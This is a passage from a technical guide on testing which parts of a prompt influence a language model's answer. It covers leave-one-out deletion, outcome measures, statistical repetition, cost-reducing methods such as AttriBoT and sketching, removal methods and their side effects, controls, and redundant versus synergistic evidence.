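- BARTScore feeds the new response to a second language model and measures how likely that model is to write the original response from it.
- SUMM works like BARTScore but uses a model trained to summarise.
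- Log NLI uses a model trained to recognise entailment, and measures the odds that the new response follows from the original.

Which of these five text measures you choose matters less than whether you use one of them or log-probability. When Monteiro Paes and colleagues ranked the parts of news articles by their influence on a summary, the rankings from the five text measures had correlations of 0.68 to 0.95 with each other, but only 0.43 to 0.58 with the ranking from log-probability. On a question-answering task, the ranges were 0.77 to 0.89 and 0.44 to 0.47. The rankings came from more elaborate methods than leave-one-out, but leave-one-out would use the same measures.

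Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend log-probability where it is available, because it identified influential parts well on every measure they used to check the results. Otherwise they favour BERTScore, which came closest to log-probability but is a rough substitute, with a correlation of 0.58 at best.

They also showed explanations of summaries to 88 machine-learning practitioners at a technology company. Here 57% judged BERTScore more faithful to the model, and 35% chose log-probability. I would give this result little weight, because readers can judge whether an explanation looks plausible but cannot see what the model used. Monteiro Paes and colleagues make much the same point about their study.

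Similarity can also fall when nothing relevant has changed. In an example from Monteiro Paes and colleagues, a model is asked where Beyoncé was born. It first responds that she was "born and raised in Houston". After a deletion, it responds that she was "born in Houston", and the similarity drops from 1 to 0.4, even though the new response answers the question just as well.

Probabilities have the same weakness. In IBM's example, each of the five passages about Alaska has a score between 0.34 and 0.48 for its effect on the probability of the original response. The model still answers "Alaska" with no passages at all, in a slightly different sentence. The passages affected the wording, but the scores don't show that the model needed them for the answer. The comparison is imperfect because the instructions tell the model to rely on the documents if there are any and on its memory otherwise,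 so deleting every document changes which instruction applies.

### Rescoring the original response or generating a new one

After deleting a part, the tester can rescore the original response or have the model generate a new one. Rescoring means computing how likely the model would be to write the original response after the shortened prompt.

Rescoring takes less compute than generating a new response because the model only processes an existing one. It also avoids the randomness of generation and detects small effects. But it doesn't show what the model would have written instead. When the probability of "seven days" falls to 0.20, the model might reply "three weeks" or say that it doesn't know. It might still reply "seven days" if every other response is less likely. The tester has to generate new responses to find out.

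Rescoring can also mislead when a response repeats itself. Suppose the chatbot writes a paragraph that begins and ends with "seven days". After the tester deletes the DVD rule, the first "seven days" becomes much less likely, but the second stays about as likely as before, because the model can copy it from the first. A tester who scored only the last sentence might conclude that the DVD rule had no influence on it.

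This becomes a serious problem with reasoning models, because the model may have quoted the DVD rule in its reasoning before answering. If the tester deletes the rule from the context but keeps the old reasoning when rescoring the answer, the model can still read the rule in that reasoning. To remove the evidence properly, the tester has to generate new reasoning and a new answer from the shortened context.

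### Which providers return log-probabilities

Anyone who runs an open model on their own hardware can rescore any response. Closed models offer less, particularly when they reason before answering.

OpenAI warns in *Create chat completion* that parameter support varies between models, particularly newer reasoning models. A participant in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes an error message for the GPT-5 series: log-probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models". Setting the reasoning effort to "none" gets around this on some models. A developer in the forum thread *GPT-5.1/5.2* reports that it works for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, but that the list of log-probabilities comes back empty when the reply has to follow a fixed data format.

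OpenAI also offers the "none" setting for GPT-5.6, and a tester can check with a single request whether log-probabilities are available with that setting. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists only settings from "low" to "max" for the company's most capable model, so this workaround is not available there. Even where reasoning can be switched off, the tester learns only which parts the model uses when it answers immediately, and it may use others when it reasons first.

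Google's newer Gemini models lack log-probabilities by design. In the thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, users report that requests that had worked until that day began to fail. J_Kvt asked in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* whether this was a fault or a decision, and was told that the models were behaving as intended.

Even when a model's weights are public, a tester who runs it on someone else's servers may not be able to get log-probabilities. Monteiro Paes and colleagues could not get them reliably from DeepSeek-V3, an open model, so they used text similarity instead. For a long study of a hosted model, it seems safer to plan a test that needs only the output text, and to use log-probabilities if they are available.

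### Random variation and repeated runs

A tester who generates new responses has to separate the effect of a deletion from chance. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 95% of the time, whatever the context contains. If the tester deletes each of 30 parts in turn and runs the model once each time, there is a 79% chance that the model will answer wrongly at least once. The part deleted in that run will then look important when it isn't.

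Setting the temperature to zero reduces this problem. Temperature controls how randomly the system chooses each token, and at zero it always picks the most probable one. But many reasoning models don't accept the setting. NVIDIA's software for filtering requests to language models removes the temperature from requests to OpenAI's reasoning models because OpenAI's interface rejects it. A table that users compiled in *Request for Compatibility Matrix* shows the same general pattern, except that GPT-5.2 accepts a temperature when reasoning is off. Even then the setting may have no effect, because one participant in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* suggests that OpenAI's interface may now silently drop such settings.

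A temperature of zero doesn't guarantee identical responses either. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the same calculation done in a different order can give slightly different probabilities. Liu and colleagues saw small differences of this kind between two ways of computing scores that should have given equal results. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can decide which one the system picks, and the rest of the response may then differ too. Sending the full prompt several times shows how much the answers vary.

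Suppose a model answers correctly in 19 of 20 runs with the full context and in 12 of 20 with one part deleted. Nine of the 40 answers are wrong, eight of them after the deletion. Fisher's exact test gives the probability that nine errors would split at least this unevenly, in either direction, if the deletion had no effect. This probability, the *p*-value, is about 0.02. A single planned comparison with that result would be significant at the usual threshold of 0.05.

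Testing 30 parts takes 30 comparisons. Even if none of the parts had any effect, up to 1.5 of them would pass the 0.05 threshold on average. The Bonferroni correction allows for this by dividing the threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives about 0.0017 here. The p-value of 0.02 is well above that, so it doesn't pass. With 20 runs of each prompt, the number of correct answers would have to fall from 19 to 9 or fewer to pass.

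More runs make smaller effects detectable. If the proportions stayed the same over 40 runs of each prompt, with 38 and 24 correct answers, *p* would be about 0.0003, well below the threshold. But testing all 30 parts this way takes 1,240 runs instead of 620.

Testing in two rounds takes fewer runs. The tester first tries every part with a few runs, then tests only the most promising parts thoroughly. If three parts reach the second round, the threshold is 0.05/3, or about 0.017. Some parts will reach the second round through luck, so that round has to use only fresh runs, including fresh runs of the full context.

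Pawar and colleagues used three runs per deletion. That can be enough for an average over many cases, but not to judge one part, because even a change from three correct answers out of three to none gives a *p*-value of 0.1.

Similarity scores also need repeats, because two responses to the same full prompt may have a similarity of only 0.92. An average of 0.91 after a deletion would then be no sign of an effect. The right baseline is the similarity between full-context responses, not the perfect score a response gets when compared with itself.

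Closed models can also change between runs. OpenAI lists some models under both an undated name and a dated version, such as "gpt-5.2-2025-12-11". A tester should use a dated version where one exists. Alternating between full and shortened prompts helps too, because any change in the service then affects both.

### The cost, and ways to reduce it

Leave-one-out takes *n* + 1 runs for a context with *n* parts, before any repeats. Since a longer context also makes each run longer, the total text to process grows roughly with the square of the context's length. A context of 100 sentences with 25 tokens each has 2,500 tokens. Deleting each sentence in turn means processing 247,500 tokens, not counting the question and the response.

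Asking the model which parts mattered would take much less computation than leave-one-out. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared the two approaches by deleting the top-ranked parts, up to 20% of the text, and measuring how far the response moved. When DeepSeek-V3 summarised articles from one news dataset, its own ranking and leave-one-out both scored 13.5 points. On another dataset, its ranking scored 10.5 and leave-one-out scored 12.3. For Granite 3.3, a smaller model, leave-one-out with log-probabilities did at least about twice as well as the model's own ranking.

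More elaborate removal methods gained little over leave-one-out in these experiments. When Llama 3 8B answered questions about short passages, leave-one-out scored 54.9 points, the two other versions of MExGen scored 56.4 and 57.0, and an older method, PartitionSHAP, scored 38.5.

Liu and colleagues developed AttriBoT to make leave-one-out affordable for large models. It combines several shortcuts, which they tested on question answering.

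The first way to reduce the computation is caching. The models read text from left to right, so the intermediate results for each token depend only on the text up to that point. When the tester deletes the tenth sentence, the model can reuse its results for the first nine. Deleting a later sentence allows more reuse. On average, caching should halve the work, but Liu and colleagues measured a speedup of about 1.6 times.

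A second shortcut is to test groups of sentences first. AttriBoT deletes whole paragraphs one at a time, keeps the paragraphs with the highest scores, and then tests only the sentences in those. For a context of ten paragraphs with ten sentences each, keeping the top two requires 30 deletions instead of 100. The last 20 also use a much shorter context, so the total work falls by a factor of nearly eight.

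This works if a paragraph's score is close to the sum of its sentences' scores. For Llama 70B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia pages, the two had a correlation of 0.97. The method can fail when sentences duplicate or depend on each other. AttriBoT also discards the low-scoring paragraphs before it tests the sentences. If one of those paragraphs repeated the evidence in a sentence, that sentence may look more important than it was in the full context. MExGen avoids this by leaving those paragraphs in the prompt.

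The third shortcut is to use a smaller model as a proxy. The large model writes the response, and a small model from the same family computes how likely that response is with and without each part. On HotpotQA, scores from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a correlation of 0.94 with those from the 70-billion-parameter model, and scores from a 1-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.88. The small model can also make a shortlist for the large one to score. When Liu and colleagues kept the ten sentences that the 8-billion-parameter model ranked highest, the shortlist contained 85% of the sentences with exceptionally high scores from the large model.

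Combining these methods can make the process more than 300 times faster. Scoring every part then takes about a thirtieth of the time the large model needs to write the response. The fastest combinations are somewhat less accurate. On HotpotQA, where human annotators marked the sentences that matter for each answer, a 300-fold speedup reduced agreement with these annotations by about 10%.

Someone testing a closed model can use only some of this:

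- Testing groups first works with any model, because it only changes which text the tester deletes.
- Caching depends on the provider. OpenAI lets developers mark the end of a stretch of prompt for reuse, with a minimum lifetime of 30 minutes or 12 hours. This saves work on reading the prompt but not on writing the reply, which can be the larger cost with a reasoning model.
- Proxy models are hard to justify. OpenAI sells smaller versions of GPT-5.6, but the correlations that Liu and colleagues found are for models with the same architecture and training data, which outsiders cannot verify here. The proxy would also have to score a response that another model wrote. A small open model can do this, but nobody has shown that its scores would match those of an unrelated closed model.

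### Estimating every score from fewer runs

AttriBoT's shortcuts rest on patterns that held in experiments, with no guarantee that they will hold for a new prompt. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, offer a guarantee under a stated assumption. They prove that a tester can estimate all *n* leave-one-out values to within an error proportional to ε, with 99% probability, using a number of model evaluations that grows no faster than

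$$\min\left\{n, \frac{\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}}{\varepsilon}\right\}$$

up to a constant factor. The second term does not contain *n*, so beyond some length the number of evaluations stops growing with the context. Precision is expensive, however. Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the second term by about 14.

The method allows partial deletion. Each part of the prompt has a weight from 0, which leaves it fully present, to 1, which removes it, and intermediate weights reduce the model's attention to it. The outcome measure is then a smooth function of the weights, and a Taylor series can approximate it near the full prompt. The first-order terms describe how the measure changes when the tester raises each part's weight slightly above 0. Backpropagation, the calculation used to train neural networks, gives these terms for all parts at once.

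Full deletion is a large change, so the higher-order terms matter too, but there are far too many to compute individually. The method estimates the relevant ones from the model's response to random changes in all the weights together, which Liaw and colleagues call sketches. It then deletes the parts whose estimates are least certain and measures their effects exactly.

All this assumes that the outcome measure is *stable*, meaning that the higher-order terms shrink quickly. If $T^{(r)}$ holds all the coefficients of order *r*, the guarantee requires

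$$\|T^{(r)}\|_F \le \frac{\alpha(4)}{4^r} \qquad \text{for every } r \ge 1$$

The left side is the square root of the sum of the squared coefficients, and α(4) is a constant. The error in each estimate is then at most ε times α(4). The number of evaluations needed for a given accuracy is independent of the context's length only if α(4) doesn't grow with that length. This limits how many parts can have large first-order effects, however long the context is.

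Liaw and colleagues also prove that no method with the same kind of access can do better by more than a constant factor. They describe this access as "black-box", but it includes gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in the weights. The method also needs control over the model's attention. Users of closed commercial models have neither, so for now the method is only available for open models. It also assumes a deterministic outcome measure, such as the log-probability of a fixed response, so it doesn't cover responses that the model generates at random.

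The constant factors are large. With the settings in the proof, an ε of 1/16 and a 99% chance of success would require more than 13,000 sketches, so the guarantee would save nothing on a context with fewer parts than that. The method may need far fewer in practice, but there is little evidence so far. Liaw and colleagues tried it on a single prompt with Llama-3.2-1B and 12 short passages, one saying that a ceramic coating turns blue when heated. They directly measured the effect of deleting that passage and estimated the effects of deleting the other 11 from eight sketches, repeating the experiment 128 times. The estimates varied less than those from an earlier sketching technique, and the coefficients shrank in size over the first four orders, as stability requires. Liaw and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept and acknowledge that, with 12 passages, deleting each one in turn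 may be faster.

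## How the method of removal changes the result

Deleting a sentence from a prompt also shortens the prompt, moves the text around the gap and can leave other sentences hard to follow. Any of these changes can affect the answer. Suppose a museum's records contain three sentences, and someone asks a model when Maria Lopez stopped being director:

- "Maria Lopez became director in 2015."
- "She resigned in 2018."
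- "The next director started in January 2019."

The model answers "2018" with a probability of 0.90. When the tester deletes the first sentence, the probability falls to 0.30, which gives a leave-one-out score of 1.10. The deletion removes the evidence that Lopez held the post, but it also leaves "She resigned in 2018" with nobody for "she" to refer to, so the score reflects both the lost evidence and the damaged text.

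To separate them, the tester can replace the first sentence with one that names Lopez but leaves out the post, such as "Maria Lopez grew up in Seville." Suppose the probability is then 0.75. Losing the appointment accounts for ln(0.90/0.75), or 0.18, of the score, and losing the name accounts for the other 0.92, so the sentence mattered mainly because it identified "she".

The tester can also treat the first two sentences as one part and delete them together. This leaves no stray pronoun, so the score reflects only the lost evidence, but it doesn't show how much each sentence contributed. A third option is to write "Maria Lopez resigned in 2018" in every run, including the one with the full context. This also avoids the stray pronoun, but the tested prompt then differs slightly from the one the user sent.

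### Six ways to remove a sentence

| Method | What the first sentence becomes | Question the test answers | What else changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | nothing | What would the model answer if the sentence had never been there? | length, the position of other text, references to the sentence |
| Placeholder | "[removed]" | What would it answer if the prompt showed a gap here? | an unusual string appears and references break |
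| Neutral text of equal length | "The museum has a garden." | What would it answer if an irrelevant sentence stood here? | a new topic appears, and references break unless the new text keeps the names |
| Similar value | "Maria Lopez became director in 2014." | Does the exact detail matter? | very little, unless other sentences depend on the detail |
| Contrasting value | "Maria Lopez became treasurer in 2015." | Does the answer change to match the new content? | a new claim appears, which may contradict other parts |
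| Rewriting by another model | "Maria Lopez joined the museum in 2015." | What would it answer if fluent text without this fact stood here? | wording and tone change, and the rewriter may add information |

These methods can give different results for the same text. *Which Words Matter Most in Zero-Shot Prompts?* (2025) describes testing each word of a short instruction by replacing it with a synonym, replacing it with a word for a related concept, and deleting it. In an instruction that begins "Take a deep breath", for example, "breath" became "pause" or "look". If the answers stay the same with a synonym but change when the word is deleted, the model needs a word with that meaning but not that particular word.

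A contrasting value removes the original evidence and also adds a rival claim to the prompt. This helps a tester who wants to know whether the model is answering from memory, but it can exaggerate how much the original sentence mattered. A rival claim can have a large effect. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Yinuo Liu (2026) hid a made-up fact, such as the secret code of a river, among sentences of the same form. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, the log-probability of the right code fell by an average of 0.02 when no other sentence gave a code for the river, and by 2.24 when at least one did.

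The tester can also try several random values and average the results, so that no single replacement determines the score. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) distinguishes values that fit the rest of the input from values drawn independently of it. Independent values avoid the problem Covert and colleagues describe, where inputs the model doesn't use look important. But they can produce nonsense, such as a director who starts in 2020 and resigns in 2018.

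### Inputs unlike the training data

A common objection to removal tests is that they run the model on out-of-distribution inputs, meaning text unlike anything it was trained on. The model hasn't learned to handle half a sentence or a row of placeholders, so its answer may change because the input is strange rather than because the evidence is missing.

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, showed that models can behave oddly when words are removed from their input. Their procedure, input reduction, repeatedly deletes the least important remaining word for as long as the model's answer stays the same. They applied it to the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" and left the passage containing the answer unchanged. Input reduction shortened the question to "did", yet the model still answered correctly, and its confidence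 rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

Feng and colleagues found the same pattern in reading comprehension, in judging whether one sentence follows from another, and in questions about images. The reduced inputs averaged between 1.5 and 2.3 words. People's reading-comprehension score fell from 81 to 32 out of 100 when they were given the reduced inputs. The researchers attributed the pattern to overconfidence, because the models hadn't been trained to be uncertain about nonsense. After they added this training, the reduced reading questions grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words on average, with no loss of accuracy on normal questions. So when a model keeps its answer after a removal, the remaining text may not contain enough evidence for that answer.

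More recent language models also tolerate heavy cuts. In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026), researchers could remove 38% to 87% of the characters in a prompt containing worked examples, depending on the model and temperature, while preserving the substance of the output. They attribute this to redundancy, which is plausible because worked examples repeat the same pattern.

A model can also fail when enough information remains. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, took an image classifier with an accuracy of 76.68% and replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a constant value. Accuracy fell to 0.5%. When they trained models from scratch on images damaged in the same way, accuracy was 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore contained most of the information needed, and the first model may have failed largely because the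 images were unfamiliar.

The ROAR benchmark (short for "remove and retrain") tests methods that rank pixels by importance. It replaces the top-ranked pixels in every training and test image, trains new models and measures how far accuracy falls. Three widely used methods did no better than a random ranking. But the rankings were meant to explain the original model, and the new models may learn to use pixels that the original didn't use. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports that the benchmark favours blurry importance maps. Outsiders can't apply this test to a commercial language model, because they can't retrain it.

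In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) thought that Hooker and colleagues had found a real problem but argued for it badly. If a tester replaces part of the input and a trained model's prediction changes, the replacement caused the change. This holds even if a different model, one that had learned to handle such inputs, might have responded differently.

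Hase and colleagues object for a different reason. People expect an explanation to show what the model learned from its data, but on unfamiliar inputs the model's output depends heavily on accidents of training, such as its random starting weights. In their example, a model has learned to label single words as positive or negative. To score a word, the tester replaces it with a mask token, which the model never saw while learning this task. The model's prediction for that token is largely arbitrary, yet every word's score depends on it.

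Hase and colleagues compared five removal methods on two text classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, by removing the same random words with each method and measuring the loss of accuracy. Replacing words with a mask token, or blocking the classifier's attention to them, reduced accuracy the least. Deletion reduced it by up to 4.7 points more than blocking attention did. Averaging over plausible replacements was often more than 10 points worse than the best method. When the researchers trained BERT on text with random words missing, the differences almost disappeared. The original training of both classifiers included mask tokens, but that of most chat models does not, so the good result for mask tokens may not apply to chat models.

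The objection is weaker for leave-one-out than for methods that remove a lot of text at once. In *Double Trouble* (2021), deleting one word lowered accuracy by 1 to 5 points across three datasets, while deleting about half the words, as LIME does, lowered it by 16 to 26. Part of the larger loss must come from missing information, but a sentence missing half its words is also much stranger than one missing a single word. Removing one of ten documents from a prompt leaves an ordinary prompt, because users often send prompts with nine documents.

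Placeholders are more of a concern because they may be unfamiliar to the model. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) argues that replacing a word with a mask token, as in "He is a [MASK] hand", cancels the word's meaning without creating out-of-distribution artefacts. This is hard to accept for a model that rarely sees such a token in ordinary text.

*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) studies missingness bias, a distortion in which the placeholders used for removed input push a model's predictions towards particular answers. One classifier correctly found a tumour in a brain scan, then changed its answer to "healthy" when the researchers blacked out irrelevant areas and left the tumour visible. They measure the bias by comparing how often the model gives each answer with and without placeholders.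 Their experiments include Llama-3.1-8B answering medical exam questions with some words replaced by "UNKWORDS". Other replacements, including plain deletion for text, gave inconsistent results across their datasets.

Sridhar and colleagues correct the bias by adjusting the model's output scores, without retraining the model. The adjustment needs the score of every possible answer, which many commercial services do not return. It also aims to make predictions on damaged inputs match those on the originals, but some shift is legitimate, because it is sensible for a model to answer "cannot tell" more often when text is missing.

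### Fluent replacements from another model

One way to avoid broken text is to have a second language model fill the gaps fluently. In *LIME-LLM*, Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026) adapt LIME in this way. They mask some words of a text, have Claude Sonnet 4.5 fill the gaps, and leave the other words unchanged. For half of the versions, they use neutral infill, in which they instruct Claude to preserve the classifier's original label. The other half use boundary infill, which aims for a different label, for example by replacing "terrible" with "great". LIME-LLM then fits its weights to the classifier's predictions for 20 such versions.

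The researchers tested it on BERT classifiers with 150 short texts, 50 for each of three tasks. They compared each method's word ranking with the words human annotators had marked as important. A ranking's score is the probability that it places a marked word above an unmarked one, so a random ranking scores 0.5.

| Method | How it alters the text | Sentiment | Toxicity | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
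| LIME-LLM | fills gaps, keeps other words | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |
| LIME | deletes random words | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| Partition SHAP | removes groups of words | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| LLiMe | paraphrases freely | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |

LIME-LLM came first on all three tasks, but LIME's scores look suspicious. Random errors caused by broken text should pull a ranking towards 0.5, but LIME's scores fell far below that for toxicity and grammar. Reversing its ranking would have given 0.664 for toxicity and 0.745 for grammar, both better than LIME-LLM, which may point to a problem with how the evaluation treated positive and negative weights. Partition SHAP is a more convincing baseline, and LIME-LLM beat it by between 0.05 (grammar) and 0.15 (sentiment).

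The infilling also adds information. Claude receives a target label, and the method favors masking words that already seem important, such as strong sentiment words. When the aim is to change the label, the method also forbids replacing those words with synonyms. The explanation therefore depends partly on what Claude has learned about sentiment or hate speech, and agreement with human annotators may partly reflect Claude's agreement with them. The researchers' comparison of rewriters supports this concern. With the same toxicity classifier, the score was 0.550 when GPT-4.1 filled the gaps and 0.659 when Gemini 3 Flash did.

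With longer contexts, a rewriter could also put the evidence back. Asked to remove Lopez's appointment, it might write "Maria Lopez, the former director, lived in Seville", which still links her to the post. Testers who use rewritten text should list the claims in each version and discard any version that keeps the target fact or adds a new one relevant to the question. Some rewriters will also refuse to produce the text. LLiMe produced no valid explanation for 86% of the toxicity examples, probably because safety filters blocked the paraphrases.

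### Length, position and formatting

Removing text also shortens the prompt, which can change the answer even when the remaining text is fluent. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, inserted irrelevant essays between the evidence for a problem and the question. With 30,000 tokens of input, Llama-3.1-8B could still repeat 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems word for word, but its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%. With blank space in place of the essays, accuracy still fell, but by less.

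Larger closed models lost less accuracy. With 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school mathematics problems and 1 point on general knowledge, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on the mathematics. These models are now old, and newer ones may be less sensitive. But the effect varies in direction as well as size, so a tester can't correct for length by subtracting a fixed amount.

Liu reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. In the task of finding a secret code, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy stayed at or above 0.96 with up to 32,000 tokens of neutral text around the evidence. It fell to between 0.11 and 0.21 at the longer lengths when the surrounding sentences had the same form as the evidence, with many giving rival codes. The type of task may explain part of the disagreement, since finding a stated fact is easier than reasoning from it. The filler matters too. On general-knowledge questions,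 the same model's accuracy was 59.1% without padding, 57.5% with about 4,000 tokens of neutral text, and 36.0% with a similar amount of blank space. Blank space is therefore a poor neutral filler, even though it contains no information.

Deleting one 25-token sentence from a 2,500-token context shortens it by 1%. Changes in length are more likely to affect tests of sufficiency, because these tests delete most of the context. Du and colleagues found that Mistral-7B solved 35.5% of mathematics problems with 26,250 tokens of essays in the prompt. When the model first copied out the relevant text and then worked from that copy alone, it solved 66.7%. A small set of parts can therefore produce a right answer that the model would not have reached with the full context.

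Deletion also changes positions. Removing a 5,000-token document from the middle of a prompt brings everything before it 5,000 tokens closer to a question at the end. To check whether distance explained their results, Du and colleagues put the evidence directly before the question and the blank space before both. Accuracy still fell by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral, so length had an effect even when the distance stayed the same.

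With an open model, the tester can hide text from the model's attention and leave the other tokens in place. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) uses this method because deletion would shift positions and require retokenizing the text. But hiding a long stretch leaves a gap in the positions, which models don't encounter in training. In Liu's experiments with 32,000 tokens, hiding neutral text lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy by 46 points, though accuracy didn't fall when the same text was visible. Attention masking did well in tests by Hase and colleagues, but they used much shorter inputs.

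Small changes in formatting matter less on average but can still change individual answers. *perturber* (2026), which describes a service for altering text without changing its meaning, reports tests on 1,172 science questions. Extra spaces lowered accuracy by 0.34 points, repeated characters by 1.88 and realistic typing errors by 2.30. Deletion can cause similar defects, such as a double space, a list that jumps from item 2 to item 4, or a heading with nothing under it. The tester can fix most of these defects by renumbering lists and removing empty headings, and should make the same kinds of repair in every run.

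### Controls

Any edit can change the answer, so the tester needs to know how much a harmless edit would change it. One control is to delete irrelevant text of the same length from a similar place in the prompt, several times, with different text each time. If deleting the sentence about Lopez's appointment gives a score of 1.10 and five control deletions give scores between 0.02 and 0.15, length and position are unlikely to explain the result. If the sentence had scored 0.12, the tester would have no reason to call it important. None of the control deletions removes the referent of a pronoun, so they don't show whether the score is high because "she" lost its referent. The replacement sentence about Seville does address that problem.

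*Compared to What?* (2026) applies the same idea to edits that alter text without deleting it. The researchers measure what fraction of the tokens an edit changes, then ask a language model to paraphrase the prompt while changing a similar fraction. They liken these paraphrases to a placebo because paraphrasing should not affect the answer.

*Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) identified the sentences that seemed to make a model's output negative. Paraphrasing them lowered the average negativity score from 0.39 to 0.28, while paraphrasing the same number of random sentences lowered it to 0.31. Most of the reduction therefore did not depend on choosing the right sentences. The comparison slightly understates the benefit of choosing them, because in 31.6% of cases the random sentence was also one of those identified.

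To keep positions fixed, the tester can replace the part with visible neutral text that has the same number of tokens. Liu recommends this control for any claim about the effect of length. The filler should be ordinary prose on an unrelated subject, since blank space and hidden text can themselves hurt the model's performance. If later sentences refer back to the replaced part, the filler must also keep the names they depend on.

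The last control is to repeat the test with a second removal method and compare the rankings. For Lopez, the results might be:

| Sentence removed | Score after deletion | Score after neutral replacement |
|---|---|---|
| resignation | 2.89 | 2.71 |
| appointment | 1.10 | 0.18 |
| next director | 0.41 | 0.41 |

The resignation ranks first with both methods, so the tester can be fairly confident that the answer depends on it. The appointment falls from second to third, which shows that its high score came mostly from the stranded pronoun. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) averages its results over deletion, attention masking and mask tokens so that no one method dominates. But an average would have hidden the disagreement over the appointment, so it is better to report each method's scores separately. Repeating every test with a second method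 doubles the number of runs. If that is too many, the tester can repeat the test for only the few parts on which the conclusion depends.

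## Evidence stated twice and evidence that works only together

Leave-one-out tests each part while all the others are present, so its scores can mislead even when the removal has no side effects. If two sentences state the same fact, the model can use one when the other is removed, so both can score zero. If the answer needs two sentences together, removing either one is enough to lose it. Each sentence then gets the full effect of losing the answer as its score, and the two scores add up to more than the effect of removing both sentences.

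The footbridge example contains both problems. The model answers "2014" if it has C, which gives the reopening year, or both A and B, which together imply it. With all four sentences in the prompt, every leave-one-out score is zero. If the prompt contains only A, B and the irrelevant D, then A and B each score 1. Their scores add up to 2, but removing both loses only one right answer.

### The interaction between two parts

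A tester can tell redundancy from synergy by also removing the two parts together. For parts *s* and *t*, the interaction is

$$\Delta(s,t) = v(U) - v(U \setminus \{s\}) - v(U \setminus \{t\}) + v(U \setminus \{s,t\})$$

where *v* is again 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. This equals the sum of the two leave-one-out scores minus the effect of the joint removal. A negative interaction indicates redundancy and a positive one indicates synergy.

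| Context | Parts removed | Calculation | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | A and C | 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 | −1 |
| A, B, D | A and B | 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 | +1 |
| A, B, C, D | A and B | 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 | 0 |

A and B work together, but their interaction is zero in the full context because the answer stays the same without them as long as C is present. If the context states a fact three times, every pair of copies also has an interaction of zero, because removing two leaves the third. The answer changes only when all three are removed.

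Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, divide credit among several cooperating models. They use a version of the interaction that covers sets of any size and builds up from nothing:

$$c_T = \sum_{R \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|R|}\, v(R)$$

For the footbridge, the coefficients are +1 for {A, B}, 0 for {A, C} and −1 for {A, B, C}. Starting from an empty prompt therefore shows that A and B work together, but not that A and C are redundant, because A does nothing without B. A pair's interaction in the full context is the sum of the coefficients of every set that contains the pair. This sum is 0 − 1 = −1 for A and C, and 1 − 1 = 0 for A and B.

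The sign of the interaction can also depend on the outcome measure. Suppose an answer has a probability of 0.80 with the full context. Removing either of two parts lowers it to 0.40, and removing both lowers it to 0.20. The interaction is +0.20 in probabilities but zero in log-probabilities, because removing one part halves the probability whether or not the other is present. Testers should therefore choose the measure before they see the results.

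A joint effect larger than the sum of the separate effects indicates synergy when a tester adds parts to an empty prompt, but redundancy when the tester removes parts from a full prompt.

*CUE-R* (Jain and Vedam, 2026) removed supporting passages from 51 HotpotQA questions and measured F1, the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. Removing the first passage lowered F1 by 0.205, removing the second lowered it by 0.186, and removing both lowered it by 0.493. The interaction is 0.205 + 0.186 − 0.493, or about −0.10, which indicates redundancy, although the paper calls it synergy. In 13.7% of the questions, removing either passage alone did not change the answer but removing both did, as with A and C.

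This is surprising, because HotpotQA questions are meant to require facts from more than one passage. The model may sometimes have been able to guess the answer from one passage alone. An average can also mix redundant pairs with synergistic ones, so testers should calculate the interaction for each question before averaging.

### Repeated facts in long documents

Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured how often long documents repeat the facts that benchmark questions ask about. Benchmarks usually mark one or a few places in the document, called the gold locations, as the source of the answer. Yuan and colleagues divided each answer into the facts it requires, such as a company's net income in a particular year, and looked for copies of each fact, meaning any other places that establish it on their own.

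A strict copy gives the same value for the same thing, such as "fully 92%" for "92%". A loose copy supports the same conclusion less precisely, such as "about a third" for 33%. The gold locations and the strict copies form the fact's equivalent set. Passages that establish a fact only in combination do not count as copies, so if A and B together establish what C states alone, they are not a copy of C.

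Claude annotated 420 questions from two benchmarks by searching the documents for key words and numbers, reading the surrounding text, and checking page images when needed. Two people then re-annotated 60 of the questions without seeing Claude's labels. Both confirmed strict copies in 28 of the 30 questions where Claude had reported them, and both found copies in 4 of the 30 where it had reported none.

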